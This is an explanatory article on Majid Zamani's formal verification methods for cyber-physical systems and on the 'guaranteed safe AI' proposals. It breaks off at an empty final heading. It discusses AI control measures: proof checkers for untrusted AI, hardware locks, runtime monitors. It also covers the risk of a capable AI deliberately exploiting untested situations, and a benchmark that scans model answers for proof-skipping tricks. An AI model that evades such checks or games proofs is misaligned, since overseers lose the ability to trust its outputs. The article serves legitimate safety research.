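# Majid Zamani's formal methods and the proposals for provably safe AI

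## Safety proofs from known equations, from 2004 on

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as its designers require. Majid Zamani, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, applies them to cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes controlled by software, such as self-driving cars, drones and insulin pumps. For some of these systems, researchers can compute a controller together with a proof that it keeps the machine out of danger. Since 2023, researchers including David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have called for proofs of the same form about AI in general, in a family of proposals known as "guaranteed safe AI". It is unclear whether anyone could produce such proofs, because they may depend on properties that only fairly small, well-understood machines have.

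Zamani has made no known public statement on guaranteed safe AI, and he may or may not share the aims of the proposals. His work shares mathematics and some co-authors with them, and the documents of research programmes also link the two.

Zamani received a doctorate in electrical engineering and a master's degree in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, both in 2012. He was an assistant professor at the Technical University of Munich from May 2014 to January 2019. He then moved to the University of Colorado Boulder, where course records show him teaching from the fall of 2019. He is an associate professor there and leads the Hybrid Control Systems Lab. His faculty page, *Majid Zamani*, also lists a starting grant from the European Research Council in 2018 and a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation in 2022.

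### What goes into a proof

The state of a machine is a list of numbers, which for a car might be its position, heading and steering angle. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state, the control input and any disturbance, such as a bump in the road. A specification is a mathematical statement of what the machine must always, eventually or never do. A typical specification is "never touch an obstacle, and eventually reach the parking bay". Engineers write specifications in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until".

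Given a system's dynamics and a specification, formal methods can be used for verification or synthesis. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Zamani co-wrote, describes verification as deciding whether a given system meets its specification, or with what probability if its behavior is partly random. Synthesis computes a controller that enforces the specification on a system that doesn't yet have one. The field calls the result correct-by-construction control because each step of the computation comes with a guarantee.

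In both jobs, testing cannot cover every physical state, because states consist of real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. Zamani's work has mainly used two ways around this obstacle.

### Turning a machine into a finite game

A finite abstraction is a model with finitely many states and a proved relation to the real machine. Algorithms from computer science can search it exhaustively. Rungger and Zamani's 2016 software tool, *SCOTS*, carries out the whole procedure. In one of their test cases, a vehicle has to drive across a ten-by-ten square to a target while avoiding obstacles. Its state consists of three numbers, two for position and one for heading, and its controller sets speed and steering angle.

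The tool first divides the state space into cells. A spacing of 0.2 in each direction gives about 91,000 cells for the vehicle's state space.

Next the tool works out which cells the vehicle can reach from each cell. It takes the midpoint of a cell, picks one of finitely many inputs, and solves the vehicle's equations over one sampling period. Trajectories from other points in the cell end elsewhere, so the tool also needs a growth bound, an upper limit on how far apart trajectories can drift in that time. With a single state variable, no disturbance and a growth rate of at most L, two points at distance r are at most r·e^(Lτ) apart after time τ. If L = 1 and τ = 0.3, a cell that extends 0.1 to either side of its midpoint spreads to 0.135 on either side and overlaps two or three cells of the original width. The tool records each of these as a possible successor. If any part of the spread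 falls outside the grid, or on an obstacle that the user has removed from it, the tool disallows that input in that cell.

The finite model defines a game in which the controller picks an input and an imaginary opponent picks which of the listed successors follows. For "reach the target", the algorithm works backwards from the target cells, repeatedly adding every cell that has an input whose successors all lie in the set collected so far, until the set stops growing. For "stay in the safe region", it starts with all the safe cells and repeatedly removes any cell that has no input keeping every successor in the remaining set, until nothing changes. The finite model has a winning controller exactly when the starting cells lie inside the final set.

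On the real vehicle, the controller measures the state, finds the cell that contains it, and applies the input stored for that cell. This is sound because any input the model allows in a cell is available at every real state in that cell, and every state the vehicle can reach with that input lies in one of the listed successor cells. The opponent in the game can therefore choose any outcome that could occur on the real vehicle. The controller needs to know only which cell the vehicle is in, and the method can account for sensor error if its bound is known.

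The guarantee depends on the user supplying a correct bound on the growth rate. In the published examples, Rungger and Zamani solve the equations with a Runge–Kutta scheme, a standard numerical approximation, so the guarantee also assumes that the scheme's error is negligible. The method can also fail to find a controller for a machine that is controllable, because the successor lists can include states the machine would never reach. A finer grid may or may not help.

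The serious problem is the size of the computation. The vehicle problem has only three state variables, but its 91,000 cells produced 37 million transitions. SCOTS took 100 seconds to compute them and another 413 to solve the game. At 100 cells per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 cells, three need a million and six need a trillion. Inputs multiply the count further, and Samari and colleagues describe the computation as growing exponentially with the dimensions of both the state and the input.

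Faster software only slightly increases the number of state variables these tools can handle. A tool from the armed forces university in Munich handled the same vehicle problem, with 28 million transitions, in under three seconds, some two hundred times faster than SCOTS. Mascot, a later tool built on top of SCOTS, ran five times faster than SCOTS on a standard benchmark, according to MPI-SWS's *Mascot Scalable Controller Synthesis*. But at 100 cells per dimension, a two-hundredfold gain allows little more than one extra state variable, and a fivefold gain about a third of one. Methods that split a large system into parts and prove each part separately address the exponential growth in computation directly, but they require further assumptions.

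### Barrier certificates

The other approach does without a grid. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed proving safety with a single function of the state. (Hybrid systems are those that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns a heater on.) The function B has to satisfy three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
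- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves, whatever the disturbance does.

If such a B exists, the system is safe. Every trajectory starts where B is at most zero, and B cannot rise along it, so the trajectory never reaches the unsafe states, where B is positive. The states where B equals zero form a barrier between the trajectories and the unsafe states. This method proves safety without computing the trajectories.

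Suppose a system has one state variable, x, that shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the next state is x' = 0.9x. It starts within 0.1 of zero, and every state at distance 1 or more from zero is unsafe. Let B(x) = x² − 0.25. B is at most −0.24 at the start and at least 0.75 in the unsafe region. Each step multiplies x² by 0.81, so B never increases. This proves that the system never reaches the unsafe region from any of its infinitely many possible starting points.

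The 2004 paper also gives a more permissive version of the third condition, which requires the rate of change of B to be zero or negative only where B is zero. As stated, this is too weak. Suppose x increases at constant speed 1 from x = −1, the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 1, and B(x) = x³. B is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero at the only point where B is zero. All the conditions hold, yet the system reaches the unsafe region after two time units. The paper's numerical search imposes a stronger inequality, so its worked examples are still valid. But a certificate guarantees safety only if the theorem behind it is correct. For systems that move in discrete steps, *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses a permissive condition that is sound: if B is zero or negative now, it must be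 zero or negative at the next step.

To find B, Prajna and Jadbabaie fix its form in advance, say a polynomial of degree four, and leave the coefficients open. Checking that a polynomial is nowhere negative is hard in general, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative. Semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimization, can search for coefficients that make the required expressions sums of squares. This works if the dynamics are polynomials and polynomial inequalities describe the sets involved. For a fixed degree, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 210 in six, whereas the grid went from ten thousand cells to a trillion.

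One of their examples has two state variables and a parameter known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Some of its starting states take arbitrarily long to move away from an unstable equilibrium, so computing the states reachable in a finite time could not settle exactly whether the system is safe. A polynomial of degree four proves that it is. In another example, a controller switches on when one variable grows too large, and the pair wanted to prove that this variable never exceeds 5 in magnitude. Their first attempt proved it only for disturbances of up to 0.005. They then improved one part of the certificate at a time while holding the other fixed, and by the third round the proof covered disturbances of up to 1.

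### When chance plays a part

Real machines face gusts, bumps and sensor noise, so it is often impossible to guarantee that they will never reach an unsafe state. Later in 2004, *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* replaced that guarantee with an upper bound on the probability that the system reaches the unsafe set. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, extended the idea from verification to synthesis and to a wider range of specifications.

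In their version, B is never negative. It is at most a constant γ at every starting state and at least 1 at every unsafe state. Every state must also have a control input that keeps the expected value of B at the next step to at most its current value plus a constant c. The controller applies such an input in each state. They prove that, under this controller, the probability of reaching the unsafe set within T steps is at most γ + cT.

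Adding noise to the earlier toy system makes it an example of this. Its dynamics are x' = x + u + w, and the control input u = −0.1x gives x' = 0.9x + w. The noise w is drawn independently at each step, with mean 0 and variance 0.0001. As before, x starts within 0.1 of zero and is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more from zero. Let B(x) = x².

- At the start, x² is at most 0.01, so γ = 0.01.
- In the unsafe region, x² is at least 1, as required.
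- The expected value of (0.9x + w)² is 0.81x² + 0.0001, because the cross term has mean zero. That is at most x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001.

The chance of reaching the unsafe set within T steps is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.0001T. For T = 100 this is 2%.

The proof treats the system as frozen from the first moment it becomes unsafe. The expected value of B starts at no more than γ and grows by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most γ + cT. B is at least 1 in every frozen run and never negative in the others, so if more than 2% of runs were frozen, the average of B over all runs would exceed 0.02.

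The 2% bound is very loose. In the long run x varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.023, so the danger is more than forty standard deviations away, and with normally distributed noise the true risk over 100 steps is negligible. The bound is loose partly because it holds for any noise with that mean and variance, and partly because the calculation replaced 0.81x² with x². The same calculation gives the same bound with the controller switched off (u = 0), so the certificate doesn't account for the controller pulling the system back. The bound also grows with time, and at 9,900 steps it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Only a certificate with c = 0 covers an unlimited horizon, and no useful one exists for a system like this with unbounded noise, because a large enough shock will eventually come.

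Jagtap and colleagues got similarly loose guarantees in a more realistic case. A heater has to keep a room that starts between 21 and 22 degrees from falling to 20 or rising to 23 over 50 five-minute steps. With a valve that can be shut, half open or fully open, they found a certificate of degree four in about four minutes, which guarantees at least a 97.66% probability of success. With a continuously adjustable valve, the guarantee was 92.81%. When they checked their controller with a grid-based tool, the probability of success was above 99.9%, so the certificates overstated the risk more than fortyfold. But the grid needed only 314 cells because the room has a single state variable, and grids work best on such small systems. The paper's other test, keeping a car in its lane, uses a model of a BMW 320i with four state variables.

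For specifications more complicated than "avoid this region", the method translates violations of the specification into an automaton, a diagram of the stages a run must pass through to violate it. A barrier certificate bounds the probability of moving from each stage to the next. Multiplying these bounds along each path and adding the products gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

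### When no certificate turns up

A certificate is a proof once it has been found and checked, but a failed search for one is inconclusive. The system may be unsafe, it may be safe but have no certificate of the chosen form, or the search may have missed one that exists. Jagtap and colleagues acknowledge that a stochastic system may have no barrier certificate at all, and that no algorithm is certain to find one that exists. Their search for a certificate for the three-position valve picks coefficients that work at a finite sample of states, looks for a state where they fail, adds that state to the sample and repeats. It may find a valid certificate, prove that none of that form exists, or run forever.

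The usual response is to try a richer form, such as a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more computation. Oumer and colleagues instead use several simple functions together. The first covers a single step, the next covers two, and so on until one covers all further steps.

Since 2021, much of the work by Zamani and his co-authors has relaxed the conditions on barrier certificates or extended them to specifications that plain certificates handle badly. With k-inductive certificates, which date from 2021, B may rise a little at up to k − 1 single steps, provided it does not rise over any k steps taken together. Samari and colleagues explain that this raises the chance of finding a certificate where no ordinary one exists.

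*Closure Certificates* (2023) introduced closure certificates, which are functions of two states instead of one and must be non-negative whenever the system can get from the first state to the second. Tracking pairs of states makes it possible to prove that a system enters some region only finitely often. In *Control Closure Certificates*, Murali, Oumer and Zamani (2025) use these functions to compute controllers for requirements such as "return to the charging station infinitely often".

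*HyperCertificates* (Murali, Falah and colleagues, 2026) deals with properties that compare several runs of a system, such as opacity, which requires that for every run starting in a secret state, some run from a non-secret state looks the same to an outside observer. An earlier barrier method for such properties, from *Verification of Hyperproperties for Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues), matches the two runs step by step. It can fail on opaque systems because the right match may depend on where the secret run goes later. HyperCertificates add a closure certificate that lets the match take those later states into account.

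## Safety proofs from data and for neural networks, 2020 to 2026

The proofs described so far start from a machine's equations, but for many machines nobody has written those down. In CU Boulder's *Zamani CAREER award to bridge the gap between industry and academia*, Zamani says that when he asks companies for a model of their self-driving car, they tell him, "we don't have a model. We have the actual car or its simulator". A machine can contain thousands of components and perhaps hundreds of interacting programs, and he adds that a model of them all would be too complex to use even if someone built it. Companies have data, because cheap sensors can record a car while a person drives it.

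In his CAREER project, which runs from 2022 to 2027, Zamani therefore tries to do without the model. *A Data-Driven Approach for Verification and Control of Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes to verify machines, or compute controllers for them, directly from their recorded behavior, with a stated confidence in the result. The planned test cases are artificial pancreas systems and a team of scale-model cars.

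Samari and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred articles on such methods, which they divide into indirect and direct approaches. Indirect methods first estimate the dynamics from data and then verify the estimated model. *Formal Methods and Machine Learning for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Lahijanian, Frew and Zamani, 2024) describes an indirect method that learns a model with error bounds, turns it into a finite abstraction whose transition probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers, and computes a controller for that abstraction. It then uses data from operation to tighten the error bounds. Valid error bounds are hard to obtain because, as Samari and colleagues note, the mismatch between an estimated model and the real system is hard to quantify. They add that the indirect approach works mainly for linear systems and a few classes of nonlinear ones.

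Direct methods compute a certificate straight from samples, which avoids modeling error. But the samples are finite and the system has infinitely many states, so a further assumption has to relate the samples to the other states. It may be a statistical assumption about how the samples were drawn. It may be a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change as its input changes. Or it may concern the structure of the system. For example, if a higher temperature now always means a higher temperature at the next step, two samples bound the next temperature for every starting temperature between them.

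### From samples to a certificate

*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, including Zamani, 2021) combines the statistical and Lipschitz assumptions for systems whose equations and noise distribution are both unknown. It uses the stochastic barrier conditions from the previous section, rescaled so that B is at most 1 at every starting state and at least λ at every unsafe state. With c as before, the probability of reaching the unsafe set within T steps is then at most (1 + cT)/λ.

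They first draw N states at random from the whole state set. They run the system for one step from each state, many times, and record where it lands. The average of B over those landing points replaces the expected value, which nobody can compute without the equations. A small margin δ allows for the error in the average.

Next they write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and choose the coefficients so that the conditions hold at all N sampled states with as much slack as possible. This is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly even with millions of samples.

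The last step extends the result to the unsampled states. A theorem about random sampling shows that, with high confidence, the conditions fail on at most a small fraction ε of the state set. This alone doesn't prove safety, because the car might crash in that fraction. But if every ball of radius r contains more than a fraction ε of the states, the failing states cannot fill a whole ball, so every state is within distance r of one where the conditions hold with the computed slack. If the conditions change by at most L per unit of distance, the slack shrinks by at most L·r between those two states. The certificate is therefore valid everywhere if the computed slack is at least L·r.

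The samples must be independent and cover the entire state set, including the unsafe part. A simulator can easily produce such samples. Recordings of normal driving would not meet the requirement, because people rarely drive in the states that matter most.

### A car in its lane

One of their test cases is a simplified model of a BMW 320i with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. The car travels at 5 meters per second with a fixed steering angle. It starts within half a meter of the center line, and the unsafe regions begin 6 meters to either side. The algorithm uses only samples, taken from six million states with 3,000 one-step runs from each. It guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the car has at least an 80% probability of staying out of the unsafe regions for three steps, or 0.3 seconds.

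The car travels 1.5 meters in 0.3 seconds, so it could not reach a region 5.5 meters away whichever way it pointed, and the noise has a standard deviation of about a centimeter. The true risk is practically zero, but six million samples lower the proved bound only to 20%. Some of this looseness comes from barrier certificates themselves. In a similar example about three rooms that must not overheat, Salamati and colleagues got 80% from data and 87.5% when they assumed the equations were known.

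The result also depends heavily on the Lipschitz bound L. With L set to 10 and a radius r of about 0.044, the conditions could lose 0.44 of the 0.452 slack left by the optimization, so the certificate passed by about 0.01. It would have failed for any L above about 10.3. The team estimated L from the data, by computing slopes between pairs of samples and extrapolating to the maximum, and the 90% confidence does not account for the chance that this estimate is too low. Readers can check the estimate in this test case because its equations are published. The steepest condition changes by about 5.5 per unit, so 10 is safe. Nobody could make that check for a real black box, where a function that is smooth at every sample may still jump between samples. A guarantee "from data alone" therefore still depends on a Lipschitz bound that data cannot establish.

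The published proof also has a gap. Salamati and colleagues bound the averaging error with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives 99.5% confidence in the average at any one state, but the proof requires the averages at all six million states to be accurate simultaneously. In this example the margin δ is about fourteen standard deviations of the average, so the gap makes no practical difference with the Gaussian noise they used, but it could if the noise occasionally produced very large shocks.

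### Probability and confidence

The 80% means that over many runs with fresh noise, the car stays out of the unsafe regions in at least 80% of them. The 90% is the confidence in that bound, which depends on the random samples used to compute it. If many teams repeated the whole procedure, each with its own random samples, on average at most a tenth of them would get a wrong bound, and their cars might fail far more often than one time in five. More data can raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but it doesn't make the car any safer.

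In the paper's third test case, Salamati and colleagues tried to guarantee that a heater controller would have at least an 80% chance of keeping a room within a safe temperature range for five hours. They needed 1.5 million samples, after 100,000 proved too few. They could not guarantee 90% with three million samples. Sampling more states would not have helped, because no polynomial of the chosen form met the conditions at the states already sampled, and each new state only adds conditions. They would have needed a richer polynomial, or more runs from each state to allow a smaller margin δ. The controller kept the temperature within the safe range in all 10,000 simulated runs.

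### How many samples

A standard form of the sampling theorem, known as the scenario bound, makes the cost easy to calculate. Take a convex optimization with d unknowns whose solution satisfies a condition at N random states. With confidence 1 − β, the condition fails on at most a fraction ε of all states, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β equal to one in a million, ln(1/β) is 13.8, and N is 200 × 23.8, or about 4,800. Raising the confidence by lowering β to one in a trillion increases N only to about 7,500, but halving ε doubles N.

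The Lipschitz step requires a very small ε, because the share of the state set inside a ball of radius r shrinks like rⁿ when there are n state variables. Ignoring constant factors, with r = 0.1, ε must be 0.01 for two state variables, which takes about 4,800 samples, and one in a million for six, which takes about 48 million.

Salamati and colleagues use a sharper formula with the same exponent. For the car, it gives ε = 3.4 in a million, compared with 5.5 in a million from the simple bound. Their formula also includes the constant factors, which make the growth steeper. Two such cars together have six state variables, and covering them at the same resolution would take more than ten trillion sampled states. Computing a controller requires samples that cover combinations of state and input, so every input adds another dimension.

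Barrier certificates avoided the exponential growth of the grid, but when the system's equations are unknown, the amount of data needed grows exponentially instead. Zamani acknowledges this in his project plan and proposes breaking large problems into nearly independent parts, each of which needs far fewer samples.

### Neural certificates

Polynomials can take only certain shapes, so a safe system may have no polynomial certificate of manageable degree. Neural networks are more flexible. The machines themselves also increasingly contain neural networks, which makes their closed-loop dynamics harder to write down. A neural certificate is a network used as B. Training produces a candidate, and a separate check must then prove it valid.

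Nadali, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Closure Certificates*, did this for closure certificates, functions of two states that can prove a system enters some region only finitely often. They divide the state set into small cells of width ε (here a length, not a probability) and take the center of each cell as a sample. They then train a network with one hidden layer of 80 neurons on those samples. Its loss adds up the amounts by which the conditions fall short of a margin η, so a loss of zero means every condition holds at every sample with η to spare. Every state is within ε/2 of a sample, so when the loss is zero, the conditions hold at every state if they change by at most L per unit of distance and L·ε/2 is no larger than η.

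One of their examples is a pendulum balancing upright under the control of another neural network. Its state has two variables, angle and angular velocity. The pendulum must stay within a safe range of both and pass through a certain small region only finitely often. With cells of width 0.05 and an estimated L of 1.002, a condition can change by about 0.025 between a sample and the edge of its cell, well below the margin of 0.2. If the loss had not reached zero or the check had failed, they would have changed the network or the cells and trained again.

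This guarantee has no confidence level because the systems have no random noise and the samples form a fixed grid. It depends on L, however, which Nadali and colleagues again estimated. The examples have only one or two state variables, and training for the one-variable system took five hours on a high-end graphics card. Closure certificates require especially heavy computation because they take pairs of states. The pendulum needs about 1,000 cells, or about a million pairs. A system with four state variables and equally fine cells would have about a trillion pairs.

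### A certificate for the training process

Zamani also co-wrote *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025), which applies barrier certificates to the training of an image classifier, treated as a dynamical system. The state is the network's parameters, and each training update is one step. The disturbance is poisoned data, meaning training images that an attacker has altered slightly. A state is unsafe if the network's accuracy on test images has dropped by more than a chosen amount. The aim is to find the certified radius, which is the largest alteration per image that keeps the drop within that amount.

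Nobody can write this system's dynamics as a usable formula, so the team trains the classifier thousands of times on data poisoned to different degrees. They label each trained network safe or unsafe and train a second network to act as the barrier certificate. Then they freeze the certificate and test it on new training runs. The slack is now the only unknown, which reduces the number of new runs required to N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

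For a classifier of handwritten digits, they used 4,000 training runs to build the certificate and 1,800 to check it. Assuming an attacker could alter every training image, they certified a radius of 0.13 at 90% accuracy, with 99.99% confidence and a violation probability ε of 0.5%. The largest alteration that proved harmless in their experiments was 0.14. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they used 600 runs for the check. With a fifth of the training images poisoned, they certified a radius of 0.52 at 70% accuracy, compared with 0.61 in experiments, with ε at 1.5%.

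Taheri and colleagues need only 600 runs for a network with a huge number of parameters, while a car with three state variables needed six million samples, because they leave out the Lipschitz step. Their theorem covers all but a fraction ε of poisoning scenarios drawn from the distribution they sampled, and it doesn't extend to every scenario between the samples. The paper describes the result as holding under worst-case poisoning, but the theorem is weaker than that, because a real attacker chooses the scenario and may choose one from the remaining 0.5%, or one that the sampling would almost never produce. Taheri and colleagues also certify larger radii than RAB, an earlier certified defense, for example 0.12 against 0.05 on CIFAR-10 at 30% accuracy, but part of that advantage may come from proving a weaker guarantee.

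The barrier argument is also incomplete here, because it requires the certificate's condition to hold at every step of training, and the published algorithm samples only the first and last parameters of each run. Without that argument, the method is close to ordinary testing. An engineer would use the same formula for N to conclude, from 1,800 random trials without a failure, that the failure rate is probably below 0.5%.

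### Lane changes and Waymo

Zamani's most applied project, lane-changing software for self-driving cars, returns to known equations. He is developing it with a proof-of-concept grant that the European Research Council awarded him in 2023 through his visiting professorship in Munich. In CU Boulder's *Toward safer self-driving cars*, he explains why he expects proofs to work here: "These are Newton's laws." Given a car's speed and braking power, one can calculate how long it takes to stop once it detects an obstacle.

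He says his team has proved the software formally correct. Such a proof depends on a model of the car and its surroundings, and the calculation he describes begins only after the car has detected the obstacle. The next step is to run the software on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to build into a vehicle, and test it in MORAI, a detailed driving simulator. This should show whether the software keeps up in real time and whether the proved behavior holds under more realistic conditions. The test had not yet been run when CU Boulder described the project.

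Zamani names computation as the main obstacle. Driving through a city is a much larger problem than changing lanes. At a busy intersection, such a system would have to account for cyclists, pedestrians, signals, other cars and the weather, and decide in real time. His team is refining its algorithms and trying neural networks to make the methods scale.

Zamani argues against relying on testing because cars keep encountering situations that no test included. Carmakers respond to each one by adding code, and some vehicles now run on more than 100 million lines. He grants that one might call 98% of the problem solved, but the remaining 2% produces many failures over millions of miles a day. He gives the example of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars sometimes get stuck and need help from a remote operator.

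Waymo's safety record is nevertheless very good. By the company's own count, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 crashes, compared with roughly 1,030 for human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varies widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Zamani's software has no road record to compare with these figures.

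In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that repeated incidents in construction zones prompted the state's regulators to act, and that they called the cars an "imminent hazard". Construction zones are the kind of unusual situation Zamani has in mind, and a low average crash rate did not rule out trouble there. But a proof about lane changes would have prevented these incidents only if its specification had covered construction zones and the cars had detected them.

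## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and what they share with Zamani's methods, 2023 to 2026

Zamani is concerned with untested situations that arise by accident. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the organization Beneficial AI Research, worry that an AI more capable than people might look for such situations on purpose. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they therefore want powerful software and dangerous equipment to run only with a proof of safety. They argue that even a superintelligent machine cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

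### Finding proofs and checking them

The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time to check one grows only linearly. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python. People could leave the search to an AI they don't trust, because the checker would reject any invalid proof.

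Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out. AI would discover the algorithm, write the program and prove it correct.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so most of the programs that finally run would be ordinary code. A neural network would first learn the task. Then either the network would write the code itself, or a second AI would examine the trained network and reconstruct its algorithm as code. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that having the network write the code may require human-level AI, which could be too late. They expect the code to perform as well as the network because they think networks are better only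 at learning. They point out that older methods beat networks at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation, but that is weak evidence about systems such as language models.

The last part of the proposal is hardware that does not run code without a valid proof. DNA synthesizers, drones and chip factories would have similar locks, so a terrorist group trying to make and spread a virus would be blocked at several stages. The locks need proofs about physical devices, including how they respond to tampering, which Tegmark and Omohundro list as an unsolved problem. They write that one can approximate any physical system as a computation but must bound the error. The growth bound in SCOTS is a small version of such a bound, although it starts from the vehicle's equations and not from the vehicle itself.

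They also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a capable AI may find out how. This is right in principle for a fully described finite machine, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. In practice, failing to find a proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe, just as failing to find a barrier certificate doesn't.

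### Code that AI writes and proves

Tegmark has since worked mainly on software. He uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, presents 12,504 specifications in three languages and reports tests of ordinary language models on those that passed quality checks. In one task, the specification defines how a list of zeros and ones represents a number. The model must write a function that adds two such lists and prove that the result represents the sum.

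The test software first scans each answer for known tricks, such as a Lean command that leaves a proof blank. It then runs the proof checker and returns any error messages to the model, which gets five attempts on most tasks. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to automatic solvers and 63% of the usable Lean tasks come from a collection that the other two languages lack. On the easier job of verifying existing Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These results date from September 2025 and probably understate what newer models can do.

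When the team inspected a random sample of the specifications by hand, they found a handful with trivial solutions, because an AI translation had lost a condition or the human author had omitted one. A proof checker would accept a useless program that met one of these specifications.

In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. He also described work on verifying the messaging app Signal. In April 2026, his Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, an organization behind Lean, turned this work into a public challenge called Signal Shot, according to Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026). In the slides *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026), Tegmark and the foundation say that humans currently write the specifications, coding agents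 can write the proofs, and Lean checks those proofs.

The slides include a specification for a function that does arithmetic on large numbers. The output must equal the input modulo a prime, and each of its five parts must stay within a bound. A proof that the function meets this specification concerns only the code, and it also depends on assumptions. For a related project, Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* lists the verifier, its solver and the Rust compiler among the things a user still has to trust. A similar proof for a car could establish that the braking program meets its specification, but proving that the car stops in time also requires a model of the car's dynamics.

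### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the outside world part of the definition. The team included Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.
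- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides through collective deliberation how much risk to allow.
- The verifier proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations. For each state and action, a world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns the pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

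The noisy toy system from earlier fits this definition. The policy is u = −0.1x, the world model is x' = x + u + w, and the specification's number is the probability of reaching the unsafe region within 100 steps. The barrier certificate bounds this probability at 2%, so the system would qualify if society allowed a 5% risk, but it would fail a 1% limit because the bound is loose.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

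- **World models, 0 to 5.** Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, machine learning generates causal models, which people test against models from science. At level 3, experts audit the causal models fully. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world.
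- **Specifications, 0 to 7.** After no specification at all come human judges (1) and natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets (2). Level 3 is a hand-written formal specification of limited properties. Level 4 uses neural networks to represent human concepts inside a logical formula. At level 5 AI assembles the specification from parts that humans audit, and at level 6 people write a comprehensive one by hand. Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.
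- **Verifiers, 0 to 10.** Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees from the verifier.

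### Their self-driving car

One of their examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, which may include temporal logic and limits on probabilities. The world model covers a set of driving scenarios, including the rest of the car, other road users, the weather, and people's preferences. Experts write some parts of the model, and machine learning supplies others. Neural networks in the car handle perception, prediction and planning.

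The full guarantee applies only in the modeled scenarios, so a monitor checks during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the monitor predicts that they will fail, a backup controller takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The backup has a smaller specification, such as stopping without hitting anything, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

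With this arrangement, the main proof would not have to cover every construction zone. But the monitor would have to recognize that the car was approaching an unmodeled situation, and the backup would have to be safe there. The framework also makes perception part of the problem. Engineers can specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, but they cannot easily define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so proving that the car meets this requirement depends on assumptions about how often the cameras and networks miss people. Zamani's braking calculation assumes that the car detects the pedestrian.

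### Comparing the parts

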